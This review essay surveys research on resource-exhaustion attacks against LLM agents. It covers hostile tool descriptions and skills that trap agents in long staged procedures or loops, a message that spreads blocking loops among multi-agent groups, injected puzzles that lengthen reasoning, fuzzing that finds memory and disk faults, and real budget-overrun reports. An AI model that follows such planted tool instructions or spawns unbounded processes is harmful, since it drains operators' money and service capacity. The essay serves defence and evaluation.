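In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) modified tools from the ToolBench and BFCL benchmarks so that an agent had to go through several stages, writing something long at each, before the tool returned its normal, correct result. They changed only the text that the model reads, and used an automatic search to refine the wording. They tested the tools on a simulated agent adapted from an open-source program, which answered 464 questions with each of six models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large.

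The researchers counted output tokens and compared the totals with those for the same questions and an unmodified tool. Mistral Large had the largest relative increase, from an average of 87 tokens to 57,255 on BFCL, or 658 times as many. Seed-32B had the smallest, from 1,298 tokens to 85,037 on ToolBench, or 66 times as many. Seed-32B's relative increase was smaller even though it wrote about 50% more than Mistral Large under attack, because it normally writes much more.

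Most answers were still correct. The agent both went through the long procedure and answered correctly on 76–96% of questions, depending on the model and test, compared with 84–100% answered correctly with normal tools. The gap was 2 percentage points for Llama 3.3 on ToolBench and 19 for a DeepSeek version of Llama on BFCL. Some of the gap may come from runs where the agent never entered the loop, so the loop itself could have reduced accuracy by less than this.

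A cap of 16,384 output tokens applied to every call. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues gave a rival method six tool calls to match their own budget, which suggests that their loops made about six calls of roughly 10,000 tokens each. If so, a step limit of ten would not have helped either. Even without the automatic search, a version that the researchers wrote by hand produced averages of 33,000 to 71,000 tokens, though it failed more often. With Qwen-3-32B on ToolBench, it worked for 51% of questions, compared with 81% for the refined version.

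At $10 per million output tokens, 57,255 tokens cost 57 cents, while the question normally costs less than a tenth of a cent. On a server with eight GPUs answering 25 questions at a time, peak use of the KV cache rose from less than 1% to between 35% and 74%. The speed of an ordinary workload on the same server fell by about half, which other users would notice. In the worst case, with Qwen-3-32B on BFCL, it fell from 5,093 tokens a second to 1,738.

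Filters that look for suspicious content were almost useless. Two models that judge whether a conversation is safe flagged fewer than 3% of the runs, as did a prompt asking the agent to check its own behaviour. This is unsurprising, since the text was neither harmful nor off topic. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues also tried caps on tokens and tool calls, and call them unreliable because the attack often still worked within the cap. That seems too harsh, because the caps did limit the worst-case cost, which is the main reason an operator sets a budget.

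### The same method in a working agent

Dong and Lu (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tried a similar staged procedure outside a simulator. They used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that users can extend by installing "skills", packages of written instructions and scripts. Their hostile skill released its result only after several stages. They tested three strengths of the skill on three commercial models and compared median use with ordinary requests to the same agent.

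| Model | Input tokens, ordinary request | Input tokens, hostile skill | Factor | Cost, ordinary request | Cost, hostile skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363–218,697 | 4.3–16.4 | $0.02 | $0.08–$0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 147,991–154,844 | 2.7–2.9 | $0.01 | $0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 229,354–310,394 | 3.8–5.1 | $0.19 | $0.74–$1.01 |

The first version of *Clawdrain* reported a factor of 6 to 7, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues still cite that figure. The revised version reports a wider range because it covers more models and settings.

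These factors are far below 658, partly because OpenClaw can run code and the models wrote short scripts to produce the long text instead of writing it token by token. No median in the table involved more than 5,333 output tokens. The simulated agent in *Beyond Max Tokens* could not use scripts this way. The two experiments used different models and settings, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that simulator results can greatly overstate the output a real agent would write.

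Even with scripts, the agents had to reread the history. OpenClaw also includes the instructions for every enabled skill in every call, whether or not the agent uses them, so each extra call is expensive from the start. The costs in the table are upper limits, because Dong and Lu used list prices without caching discounts. At the strongest setting, at least 90% of the input came from a cache.

In the most expensive case, the Claude agent at the strongest setting used 310,394 input tokens, went through compaction and did not return the expected answer. The attack therefore counted as a failure, and a tester who counted only successful attacks would have left it out.

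Relatively few extra calls can produce a high factor. In one Gemini run that Dong and Lu traced in detail, the agent made nine more model calls than for a matched ordinary request and took 56 seconds longer. Someone waiting at a chat window might notice the delay and the repeated tool calls, but nobody would notice them in a scheduled overnight job without looking at the logs.

### Loops with no exit

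The tools in *Beyond Max Tokens* and *Clawdrain* eventually give the agent what it needs. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested tools that may never do so. They wrote 14 simple tools whose descriptions and replies led an agent to repeat text, take on side tasks or restart a checking procedure it had just completed. They added these to an agent's normal set and compared total input and output tokens with and without them.

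The increase was largest in Qwen-Code, a coding agent that normally had 44 tools. On seven programming problems, average token use with the model MiniMax-M2 rose from 45,900 to 6.5 million, a factor of 142. With GLM-4.6, it rose from 334,300 to 33.8 million, a factor of about 101, and ended about five times as high as with MiniMax-M2.

A few extreme runs probably account for much of these averages. On one problem, GLM-4.6 used 971 times its normal number of tokens. Some runs produced no output and ended only when they exhausted their budgets, which allowed 1,000 turns per session with up to 20 tool calls in each. An application with a step limit of 50 would never reach such totals, so the experiment is best read as showing what can happen when an agent has almost no limits.

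With a simpler general-purpose agent, the largest factor was 14.6. The effect on its answers depended on the task. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, most models stayed within about 10% of their normal accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On short programming tasks, three models fell below 10% accuracy, and on competition mathematics, three models lost 33 to 37 percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggest that coding and mathematics involve more checking, and that each check gives the tools another chance to send the agent back into the loop.

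In most comparisons, an agent with 100 ordinary tools and the 14 looping ones used at least as many extra tokens as an agent with only the looping tools. For GLM-4.7 on the science questions, the looping tools multiplied token use by 6.1 on their own and by 10.8 alongside the ordinary tools. The researchers suspect that ordinary calls in between make the repetition less regular. A team that tests a new tool by itself may therefore underestimate how many extra tokens an agent will use when it has other tools too.

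Making the model more concise did not prevent the loops. Lee and colleagues tried NoWait, a method that suppresses words a model often uses to start reconsidering its answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 still used 15 times as many tokens on the mathematics problems. NoWait shortens each step, but the tools increase the number of steps.

### What a factor of 14,293 cost

Zhang, Xia and colleagues built the test system DoW-Bench to study denial of wallet. They ran it 243 times on six model families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B, with both hostile and harmless tools. In one session with Mistral Large, the agent read 14,293 times as many input tokens in total as in its first call, the largest factor in this literature.

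A 14,293-fold increase in tokens is less alarming in dollars. If the first call has 100 tokens, the increase brings the total to about 1.4 million, which cost $2.86 at $2 per million. Zhang, Xia and colleagues could calculate a list price for 69 of the hostile sessions. The median was 72 cents and the highest was $3.40, about 136 times the 2.5 cents for the most expensive of nine harmless sessions. That is a serious increase, but about a hundredth of 14,293. Nine harmless sessions are too few to establish what a long legitimate task might cost. One session at $3.40 would hardly matter to a company, but a thousand at the median price would cost about $715.

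Harmless sessions can also have high factors, because they resend their history too. Their median factor ranged from 1 to 55 depending on the model family, and one GPT-4o session reached 209. An alarm set at 100 would have stopped that harmless session and missed every run of the simplest attack on Llama, where no factor exceeded 40.

The number of calls explains much of the variation. Across the models and attacks, the factor had a correlation of about 0.8 with the average number of turns. All nine runs of that simplest attack on Llama ended within two turns. In another test, 40 sessions on two models each made four tool calls, whether the tool was hostile or harmless. After caching discounts, the average hostile session cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as a harmless one. Most of the danger in these attacks therefore comes from keeping the agent running, and a hostile tool that gets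 only four calls can do little more damage than a normal one.

Whether an agent keeps going can vary greatly between identical runs. Zhang, Xia and colleagues ran one attack 11 times on Llama. At least six of the runs ended after the first call, but the highest factor was 2,437. A tester who tried this attack once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

### Long reasoning on the way to a correct answer

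An agent can also use a lot of compute without making many calls. The attack in *OTora* makes an agent reason for longer while still answering correctly. Text in the agent's input first leads it to open an outside page. The agent then reasons at length about material on that page, such as a mathematical puzzle.

The experiments covered agents for online shopping, email and operating-system tasks, with models including LLaMA-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. Reasoning tokens increased by up to 10 times and delays grew by a similar factor, while accuracy stayed close to normal. A tenfold increase is small compared with the others, but it can make an agent useless, as in the paper's example of a shopping agent that takes several minutes to put an item in the basket. A count of tool calls might show only one extra page visit.

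### Why the factors cannot be ranked

The five experiments counted different things and compared them with different baselines.

| Experiment | Tokens counted | Baseline | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Zheng and colleagues | Output | Same question, normal tool | 658 |
| Lee and colleagues | Input and output | Same task, without the 14 tools | 142 |
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues | Input | First call of the same session | 14,293 |
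| Dong and Lu | Input | Ordinary requests to the same agent | 16.4 |
| *OTora* | Reasoning | The agent's normal reasoning | 10 |

The search for the breach report shows how much this matters. If the report is normally on page 2, the agent needs three calls and reads 6,900 tokens. If the model writes 40 tokens for each search request and 100 for its answer, it writes 180 tokens in the normal run. The twenty-call run reads 182,000 tokens and writes 860. Measured as in DoW-Bench, the increase is by a factor of 121. The factor is about 26 for total or input tokens and 4.8 for output tokens. All these factors describe the same session, whose input would cost 73 cents at $4 per million tokens.

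Even with a shared baseline, the experiments would not be comparable. One agent made perhaps six tool calls, while another could make thousands. Some agents had tools that let them avoid writing long text. The models also differed in how much they normally write, which alone explains most of the gap between 658 and 66 in *Beyond Max Tokens*.

### Loops between agents

In a group of agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a loop can spread. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) gave one agent a message that led it to keep producing the same reply and pass the message on. They counted an agent as blocked once it did nothing else. The groups had three, five or ten agents and ran on AutoGen or Camel, two open-source frameworks.

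When all agents shared one conversation, blocking peaked within about two turns. In groups of ten, the message blocked between 30% of agents (GPT-3.5 Turbo in AutoGen) and 92% (GPT-4o mini in Camel). When agents could talk only to certain neighbours, blocking took roughly four to eight turns to peak and affected 57–98% of them. It peaked fastest in star-shaped groups, where every message passes through a central agent, so a tester with little time might start with the agent that has the most connections. In a separate test of free conversation among six agents, nearly all were blocked within 20 turns.

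Zhou, Li and colleagues compared their message with a simpler request that an agent repeat an action and tell the others to do the same. Their message worked better in every group with restricted connections, but results were mixed in shared conversations. Among five GPT-3.5 Turbo agents in AutoGen, the simple request blocked 74% and theirs 22%.

These results measure how many agents stopped doing useful work and how quickly, not tokens or money, so they cannot go in the same table as the other experiments. The models are also old, with Gemini 2.0 Flash among the newest, and current models may be less likely to pass such a message on. But the basic weakness is in the design of the group, because an agent that treats other agents' messages as instructions can receive a bad instruction from any of them.

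Agents can also fall into loops with each other by accident. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which studied agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system, found that they were prone to conversations that kept consuming resources. It also cites a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues that found circular exchanges in seven multi-agent frameworks. When given harmless requests, the agents in *Agents of Chaos* readily started background processes with no stopping condition. Such a process can keep running after the agent has answered, when a step limit on the agent no longer has any effect.

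### A loop without an attacker

The clearest example of an accidental loop in a single system comes from a test of recursive language models, which keep a long input outside the context window and use code to call models on parts of it. The original experiments mostly allowed one level of these calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of the tasks with the open models DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, and also let the sub-calls make their own calls.

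| Task | Model | Score, plain model | Score, one level | Score, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one phrase | DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Finding one phrase | Kimi K2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| OOLONG | DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60 | 55 |

Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink. The evidence about accuracy is weak, because each score comes from a single run of 20 questions. At the second level, DeepSeek lost three more questions on the phrase task and the equivalent of fewer than two on OOLONG. Kimi lost one question on OOLONG and none on the phrase task. DeepSeek's initial score of 0 is also misleading. According to Wang's notes, the model had found the answers but did not give them in the required format, so the rise to 42.1 may reflect better formatting more than better reasoning.

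The evidence about time is much stronger. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find a phrase on its own, 89.3 seconds with one level of calls and 344.5 seconds with two. It used fewer tokens with two levels (20,100) than with one (25,200), so anyone measuring only tokens would have thought the second level was more efficient.

One OOLONG question asked whether one label was more common than another. With two levels of calls, DeepSeek took 741.5 seconds to answer and generated 11,715 tokens. It labelled the entries, counted them and compared the totals, then kept starting new calls to check answers it already had. At $10 per million tokens, the run would have cost 12 cents, so no reasonable token or spending limit would have stopped it, but a two-minute time limit would have. Even with only one level of calls, Kimi took 1,223.6 seconds on one question and ended with a line of code instead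 of an answer.

Lee and colleagues also found, while preparing their experiment, that models sometimes looped for a long time on very hard programming problems even without a hostile tool. They therefore used only problems that all the models could normally solve, to separate the effect of the tools from that of difficulty. Live applications also face hard problems, so accidental loops are probably more common there than in these experiments' runs without hostile tools.

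### Failure modes in the logs

Hostile and accidental loops leave similar traces, and one run can show several of them:

- An agent repeats a call that is identical or nearly so. In the search for the breach report, only the page number changes, so a check for exact duplicates would find nothing.
- An agent keeps verifying an answer that is already in its history. This can do more than waste time. Lee and colleagues point out that forced rounds of refinement can spoil a correct solution.
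- An agent retries after an error without changing what caused it. The hostile skill in *Clawdrain* could demand retries, but the two successful runs that Dong and Lu traced in detail contained none. These experiments are therefore weak evidence of how expensive retries are.
- Two or more agents keep handing work or messages to each other. Each agent's own log may be short and look normal, and the circle appears only when someone combines the logs.
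- An agent gives the correct answer at many times the usual cost. The log contains no error, the user has no reason to complain, and a test of the answer passes. Only the usage record shows the difference.

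## Code analysis and fuzzing of memory, disk and parser limits

An agent can also fail without looping. If it downloads a file larger than the free space on its disk, one tool call is enough to stop the application, and the run may use only a few hundred tokens. Output caps and step limits do not prevent this, because the fault is in ordinary code that the model calls, which stores data without checking its size.

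Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can locate such places. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs and uses the results to choose the next ones, can show whether they cause an outage. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, combined the two in a tool called AgentDoS. They argue that attacks on the model itself rarely make an agent unavailable to other users, since most agents rent a model from a provider that keeps its customers apart. The agent's own server often has no such protection. (This argument covers outages only. A provider's isolation does nothing to reduce the bill.)

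### How long an agent keeps its data

Luo and colleagues studied 20 popular open-source agents and grouped the data the agents store by when the program releases it. The table also shows how many risky operations the static analysis flagged and how many of those led to an outage.

| Lifetime | Typical data | When the program releases it | Operations flagged | Outages found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
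| One turn | A web page loaded to answer one request | When the answer is finished | 1,566 | 17 (11 memory, 6 disk) |
| One session | The conversation so far | When the session ends | 286 | 5 (all memory) |
| Never released | Downloaded files, logs | Never, unless someone deletes it | 173 | 14 (all disk) |

A resource's lifetime determines what it takes to cause an outage. If the resource lasts only one turn, a single request has to exhaust it, whereas a session resource can fill up over many turns. Data that the program never releases builds up across sessions and users, so ordinary use can eventually fill the disk. About 8% of the flagged operations in this group led to an outage, compared with 1–2% in the others.

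Luo and colleagues examined 148 of these operations in the five best-known applications to find out why agents keep so much data. Of the operations that lasted for a session, only 27% stored conversation that the agent would send back to the model, while 36% kept records for developers and the rest set up the session. Of those that never released their data, 38% saved files that tools had downloaded and 62% kept logs and similar records.

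Developers tend to keep everything because they find it hard to predict which files an agent will need later. A strict limit could also stop a literature review halfway through its downloads. These are good reasons to keep downloads for a while, but not logs, which the agent never reads.

### A disk that fills one session at a time

One of the faults was in an agent that downloads files on request. Its developers had set a 30-second timeout on downloads, which Luo and colleagues estimate would limit a file to about 300 megabytes, and a limit on the number of turns per session. In the researchers' simplified version of the code, the program checks whether the turn count exceeds 10 before adding the new turn, so a session actually allows 11.

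One session can therefore save 11 × 300 megabytes, or 3.3 gigabytes. When a user opens a new session, the program clears the old conversation from memory and starts a new count, but the files stay on disk. After three full sessions, they take up 9.9 gigabytes. On a server with 10 gigabytes free, the first download of the fourth session fails. If each download takes the full 30 seconds, this happens about 17 minutes after the start. At that rate, filling 1 terabyte would take 304 sessions and about 28 hours.

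Both limits worked as written throughout. The program lacked a limit on the total size of the files and a rule for deleting them.

The 300-megabyte estimate may also be too low, because it assumes a speed of 10 megabytes a second and a faster connection would deliver more in the same time. The code also passes the 30-second timeout to the Python library requests, which uses it to limit how long the program waits for the server to send something, not how long the whole download takes. A test with a small file would not reveal the difference.

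AutoGPT, an agent with a similar fault, now limits each download to 100 megabytes and each run's folder to 1 gigabyte, and deletes the folder when the task finishes. Ten runs at once could still fill 10 gigabytes, so the server also needs a limit on the total.

### From a line of code to an outage

AgentDoS first lists every place where the code adds to a list or similar container, loads a web page into memory, parses HTML or writes to a file. It then works out how long the data lasts. A variable that exists only inside one function lasts for one turn. If the code that deletes a session also clears the variable or deletes the file, the data lasts for the session. Otherwise, the program never releases it. In a random sample of 5% of the operations, this classification was right 95.2% of the time.

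The tool drops operations that a user's input cannot affect and those where the code already checks the size. It kept 2,025 operations, and fuzzing confirmed 36 of them as faults. The static analysis list alone would therefore be a poor bug report. By contrast, most of the warnings from Hou and colleagues' search for endless loops were correct.

Most fuzzers change their inputs at random, for example by flipping single bits. This rarely works on an agent, because a damaged sentence is unlikely to make it use a particular tool. AgentDoS instead uses a language model to write the inputs. It first sends the agent the word "hi" and records the system prompt that the agent passes to its model. It then gives the language model this prompt and the names of the functions that lead to the risky operation, and asks for an ordinary request that should trigger the operation. For a function called "calculator",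 the request might ask for the value of 3 × (4 + 5).

If the agent uses the wrong tool, the language model rewrites the request based on a record of what the agent did. Once a request reaches the right operation, the model keeps rewriting it to try to make the operation use more memory or disk space. Luo and colleagues placed very large and deeply nested files on their own server for the agents to fetch.

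To choose which request to rewrite next, AgentDoS measures the resources each one used:

R = 100 × (m − m₀) / M,

where m₀ is the amount in use before the request and M is the server's total. For one-turn data, m is the highest amount in use during the request. For longer-lived data, it is the amount still in use afterwards.

Suppose a server has 4 gigabytes of RAM, with 1 gigabyte in use. A request raises memory use to 3 gigabytes, and it then falls to 1.1. R is 50 if AgentDoS is testing a one-turn resource, but only 2.5 if it is testing a store that lasts for the session. A tester who watched only the peak would pursue this request even though it adds only 0.1 gigabytes that remain in use afterward.

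AgentDoS adds a score for how well the request fits the target function, and subtracts a point for every time it has already chosen that request, so that the search doesn't keep refining one promising request forever. It reports a fault only if the agent stops responding while the operation is running. AgentDoS tests each operation for up to 20 minutes, but stops sooner if three minutes pass without reaching the operation or using much more memory or disk.

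### What AgentDoS found

The 36 faults were in 16 of the 20 agents, and none had been public before. By the time of the paper, 15 had CVE numbers, which identify software vulnerabilities in a public catalogue. All 15 were in three projects, AutoGPT, SuperAGI and AgentScope.

AgentDoS found nothing in Bisheng, where Hou and colleagues had found a loop that called the model without limit. Hou and colleagues looked for repeated model calls, while AgentDoS measured memory and disk, so the two results are compatible and an application needs both kinds of check.

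One of the larger projects fetched every web address in a request and kept all the pages in memory until it had finished. It didn't check for duplicates, so a request that repeated one address could make it store many copies of a large page. Even with that check, many different pages could still have filled the memory.

Another project kept each session's full history in memory but by default sent none of it to the model, so the history could grow without ever overflowing the context window. In some other applications, the window accidentally limits memory use because the session stops with an error when the text no longer fits. Luo and colleagues found one operation that was safe only for this reason. A larger window or compaction could remove that protection without any change to the code that stores the data.

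AgentDoS had a reported precision of 100%, meaning that every fault it reported was real. This follows almost directly from the method, since AgentDoS reports a fault only when an outage actually occurs. However, the agents ran on the minimum hardware their developers specify or, where they specify none, on 4 gigabytes of RAM and 10 gigabytes of disk. Some test files were 30 gigabytes, too large for a 10-gigabyte disk. The outages are good evidence that a limit was missing, but weaker evidence of how quickly a large production server would fail.

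The reported recall of 94.7% is much less reliable. Recall is the share of all real faults that a tool finds, and nobody knows how many these agents contain. Luo and colleagues assumed 38, counting the 36 that AgentDoS found and 2 that it missed. They found those 2 by checking 103 of the operations that AgentDoS had not reported, or about 5% of them. If the rest contain faults at the same rate, AgentDoS missed about 39 in total and its recall was about 48%. With only two misses in the sample, any recall from roughly 20% to 90% is plausible.

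One of the missed faults was in SuperAGI, which empties its working folder after every chat. A download with an unusual file name could be saved outside that folder, where the clean-up did not reach it. The sample also contained two operations that Luo and colleagues considered impractical to exploit. One was in RAGFlow, which stored model outputs of about 2 kilobytes each, and filling the memory would have taken more than 24 hours of continuous requests. A 20-minute test would miss this, but a busy service might fill its memory through normal use if nothing clears the store.

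AgentFuzz, an earlier tool for finding a different class of security fault, found 3 of the 38 faults when run on the same operations. It missed five because it opened a new session for every request, so session data never built up. It missed the other 30 because it does not measure resource use or try to increase it.

The first requests, before any rewriting, were enough to find 16 of the faults. The full search took about six hours and $44 in model charges per agent, which is cheap for a project with thousands of users. The search needs the source code, so a customer of a closed service could not run it.

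When a store fills gradually, the request that fails may come from an ordinary user who asked for very little. An operator who relies on the log entry for that request will then blame the wrong person. To find the real cause, the operator needs a record of disk and memory use over time.

### Sitemaps that list themselves

A small file with an unusual structure is enough to trigger some faults. A sitemap is a file that lists a website's pages and may also list other sitemaps. LangChain, a popular library for building LLM applications, has a SitemapLoader component that reads a sitemap and loads the pages. One of its functions fetched each listed sitemap and then called itself to read it.

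Nothing stopped the function from calling itself endlessly if a sitemap listed itself, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-2965*, the US government's record of the fault. The function fetched the same file repeatedly, occupying network connections, until it exceeded Python's limit on nested calls, which is 1,000 by default. The resulting error could crash the process.

LangChain fixed the fault by adding a maximum depth of 10. This prevents the crash, but the code doesn't record which sitemaps it has already read. If a sitemap lists itself and 200 pages, the loader adds the same 200 pages at each of ten levels, then downloads all 2,000. If the application indexes the pages for search, it stores ten copies of each, and its operator pays for them.

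A depth limit does not restrict the number of links on each level either. If the sitemap listed itself twice, the loader would make 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 further fetches within the permitted depth. If the loader recorded the addresses it had visited, it would fetch the file once in both cases. It would still need a limit on depth or total fetches for a site that generates a new address every time.

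The advisories name different packages to update. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-118* (2024), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, lists langchain 0.2.5 as the version that fixed the fault. GitLab's *CVE-2024-2965* (2024) names langchain-community instead, and NVD has switched its description between the two. A team that searched for only one package name could have missed the warning.

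OSV rates the fault's severity at 4.7 out of 10, assuming that an attacker already has access to the machine. If an application lets users enter a sitemap's address, any user may be able to trigger the fault remotely.

### Deeply nested files and recursive schemas

JSON, a common text format for data, allows lists inside lists to any depth. JSONReader, a component of LlamaIndex, another popular library, called itself to read each nested level without checking the depth. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-5472* (2025), a deeply nested file could make it exceed Python's recursion limit and crash the application. LlamaIndex fixed this in version 0.12.38.

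The program needs a depth limit, or code that goes through the levels without calling itself. A record of visited places would not help as it would with a sitemap, because the file is finite. Limiting the size of uploads hardly helps either, because each level of nested lists adds only an opening and a closing bracket. A file with 10,000 levels could be as small as 20 kilobytes.

Exposure also depends on the settings. In the code that LlamaIndex's *Json* reproduces, the reader calls its recursive function only if the developer sets an option that adds labels from higher levels to each piece of text. Python's own JSON functions also have a depth limit, so an application should handle the error raised when input exceeds it, even if this option is off.

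NVD's *CVE-2025-5302* (2025) appears to describe the same fault under a second number and links to the same fix. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity of this second record at 8.6 out of 10 (*CVE-2025-5302*, 2025) and the first at 6.5 (*CVE-2025-5472*, 2025). CVE counts and scores are imprecise measures of how many such faults exist and how serious they are.

A schema, which describes the structure that data must have, is allowed to include itself. In a schema for packing lists, for example, an item might contain another packing list. A program that checks a real list follows the schema only as far down as the list goes, so it finishes. But a program that first replaces every reference with a full copy of the definition will never finish, because each copy contains another reference.

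The problem can also arise when a serving system uses a schema or grammar to restrict what a model writes. If a grammar rule begins with itself, a simple parser may keep applying the rule without reading any text. A better parser avoids this, but the model can still open new levels of nesting until it reaches the output cap and leaves an unfinished answer that other programs cannot read. MCP servers supply the schemas for their own tools, so an application should limit the depth of schemas from outside as well as the depth of data.

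### Code interpreters asked to exhaust themselves

AgentDoS measures memory and disk but not processor time. CIRCLE, a 2025 benchmark, covers all three in built-in code interpreters, which let a model run the code it writes. Its 1,260 prompts include direct requests for wasteful code and indirect ones that give a plausible reason, such as tuning a system that adds servers when demand rises.

Promptfoo's *LLM Interpreter Resource Exhaustion*, a summary in the company's vulnerability database, lists successful attacks on seven models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-4.1. It also lists o3 Pro as part of the study, but not as an affected model. o3 Pro may have resisted the attacks, or the researchers may have used it for something else.

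The models were much less likely to refuse the indirect requests. Promptfoo does not give refusal rates, so the size of the difference is unclear. It also notes that no one has documented an independent reproduction. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Refusal is a poor measure of safety here. Engineers routinely run load tests, so a model that refused every such request would often be wrong. A model that agrees may do no harm if the interpreter runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can stop the code when it exceeds a limit. Promptfoo recommends limiting processor time, memory, disk activity and the number of processes in each session.

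A stronger test would run the same code in the sandbox without a model and record when each limit took effect. The results would not depend on whether the model complied with a request. Teams that run their own interpreter can do this easily, but customers of a built-in interpreter usually depend on limits that only the provider can set.

### Safeguards in public MCP repositories

Code analysis can also estimate how common limits are. Zhang, Xia and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of code for MCP servers and the connections to them. Only 71 (1.9%) showed any visible sign of a safeguard against runaway costs, and none showed signs of all four types they looked for. They checked some of the classifications by hand, including a targeted sample of repositories where the scan found nothing.

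These figures are weak evidence of how many working agents lack limits. A scan of server code would miss safeguards in the agent's own program, in a gateway between the agent and the server, or in the account settings at the model provider. It is also normal for a search server to have no spending cap, since it has no data on what the model costs. Many public repositories may be demonstrations that nobody uses in a live application.

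A server can also lack a safeguard without being faulty. One that returns the current temperature in a short line has little need to limit the size of its results. A server that returns database records does need a limit, and its developer is well placed to add one, for example by returning 50 records at a time and refusing requests for larger batches. The agent's program still has to limit how many times it requests the next 50.

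## Reports of runaway agents in use

Researchers deliberately set off most of the loops in the experiments. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) provides evidence from ordinary use. It catalogues 63 confirmed budget overruns from the issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects, where users report faults and developers reply in public. The cases date from 2023 to April 2026. The catalogue also includes 47 entries that are not clear reports of an overrun. In 28 of these, developers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. Another 14 are requests for such a control, and 5 mix a request with a partial report of an overrun. The paper also tests a budget tool, but the catalogue is its main contribution.

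### How Khan found and sorted the cases

Khan started with agent projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars, a measure of popularity. He kept those that offered a cost or token limit, or had an issue whose title mentioned runaway spending. He then searched their issue trackers for words such as "budget", "recursion" and "infinite loop". An issue had to meet only one of three criteria: a stated loss or multiplication of tokens, a specific mechanism, or a developer's acknowledgement of the wider problem. Of 167 candidates, 110 qualified.

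The dates are not quite consistent. Khan dates the two main searches, which supplied 109 cases, to the summer and autumn of 2025 and mentions four later additions, but 15 entries date from 2026.

A second coder, who had not seen the original labels, sorted the issues again into four types: faults that the developers had fixed, faults they had not fixed, statements by developers about the gap, and feature requests. The two sets of labels matched in 101 of 113 ratings. (There are more ratings than entries because Khan kept three from before he renumbered the catalogue.) Two people will also agree now and then by luck, especially when one label is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

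κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Given how often each label occurs, the coders would have matched on about 40 ratings by chance. That leaves 73 ratings on which they could do better than chance, and they matched on 61 of those. This gives 61/73, or about 0.84, and Khan reports 0.837.

The coders' agreement was high for the four labels, but it doesn't apply to the figure of 63, which comes from a separate, coarser sorting. The two labels for faults cover 82 entries, and filtering by label can't reproduce the 63. The coders also found it hardest to separate unfixed faults from feature requests, since a user who asks how to count tokens may be reporting a fault or requesting a feature. A different coder might well have counted 55 or 70 confirmed overruns.

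### What went wrong

Khan also sorted all 110 entries by mechanism.

| Mechanism | Entries | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that are hard to see | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget control | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings for the model provider silently ignored | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that use many tokens | 6 | 2 |

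Retry loops are the largest category, with 27 of the 110 entries. Together with growing context and delegation, they account for 51 entries, so roughly half of the catalogue concerns the kinds of growth that recursive inputs test for. But the catalogue includes feature requests and acknowledged gaps, so the 27 retry-loop entries may not all be confirmed cases.

The counts are also rough. Kappa for the mechanisms was only 0.44, less than halfway from chance to full agreement. The coders agreed well on hidden costs (0.78) and fairly well on media (0.65), but other categories overlap. For example, one user wanted to turn off retries after a timeout, and the program ignored the setting, so the report fits both the retry loop and ignored setting categories. Khan fairly calls the categories exploratory, but it is unclear how he tested them. One passage reports the second coder's results, and another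 says that a single person assigned the mechanisms and that he has no agreement figure.

### Individual incidents

A user of Danswer, an open-source search assistant for company documents, reported the largest stated loss, about $2,150 (2,000 euros) in unintended spending. This report dominates the catalogue's dollar total, so an average loss would mean little.

A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days while the program repeatedly compacted the conversation. The developers fixed the fault within two days. A second Claude Code entry refers to at least ten more reports of the same pattern, all from August to December 2025.

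Anthropic now documents one way such a loop can arise. Claude Code compacts a full context window, but a large file or tool result immediately fills it again, so the program has to compact it again. Each round requires a model call that reads a nearly full window. At $4 per million input tokens, a call that reads 200,000 tokens costs 80 cents without caching, so $235 would pay for almost 300 of them. Claude Code now stops after several such rounds in a row and displays a "thrashing" error. The user can then ask it to read the file in smaller pieces.

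In Mastra, a framework for building agents, the most expensive component was a second model that observed the agent's work. In runs with many tool calls, a single call to this observer reached up to 2 million tokens. A tester who counted only the agent's own calls would have missed those tokens. In another Mastra entry, a token limiter did not run on every pass through the agent's loop, so the developer's limit did not always apply.

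In one LangChain fault, which didn't involve a loop, a program converted an image to text characters and put them in the prompt, where they took up 254,201 tokens. This was 31 times what the model could accept, which implies a limit of about 8,200 tokens. According to the issue's title, the user received an error about the maximum context length. Such an error is annoying, but it may cost less than a successful call.

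Maintainers sometimes leave out limits deliberately. A maintainer of smolagents, a library for building agents, explained that the team had decided not to shorten the agent's past steps because doing so "would introduce silent errors". The experiments on truncation and compaction show that this concern is reasonable, but developers must then find another way to limit the history. Limits can also cause failures. An example in the documentation of Pydantic AI, another framework, exceeded its own default token limit and failed. When a user asked how an agent built with OpenAI's Agents SDK could end gracefully at its step limit, a maintainer admitted that there was nothing "amazing" to offer yet.

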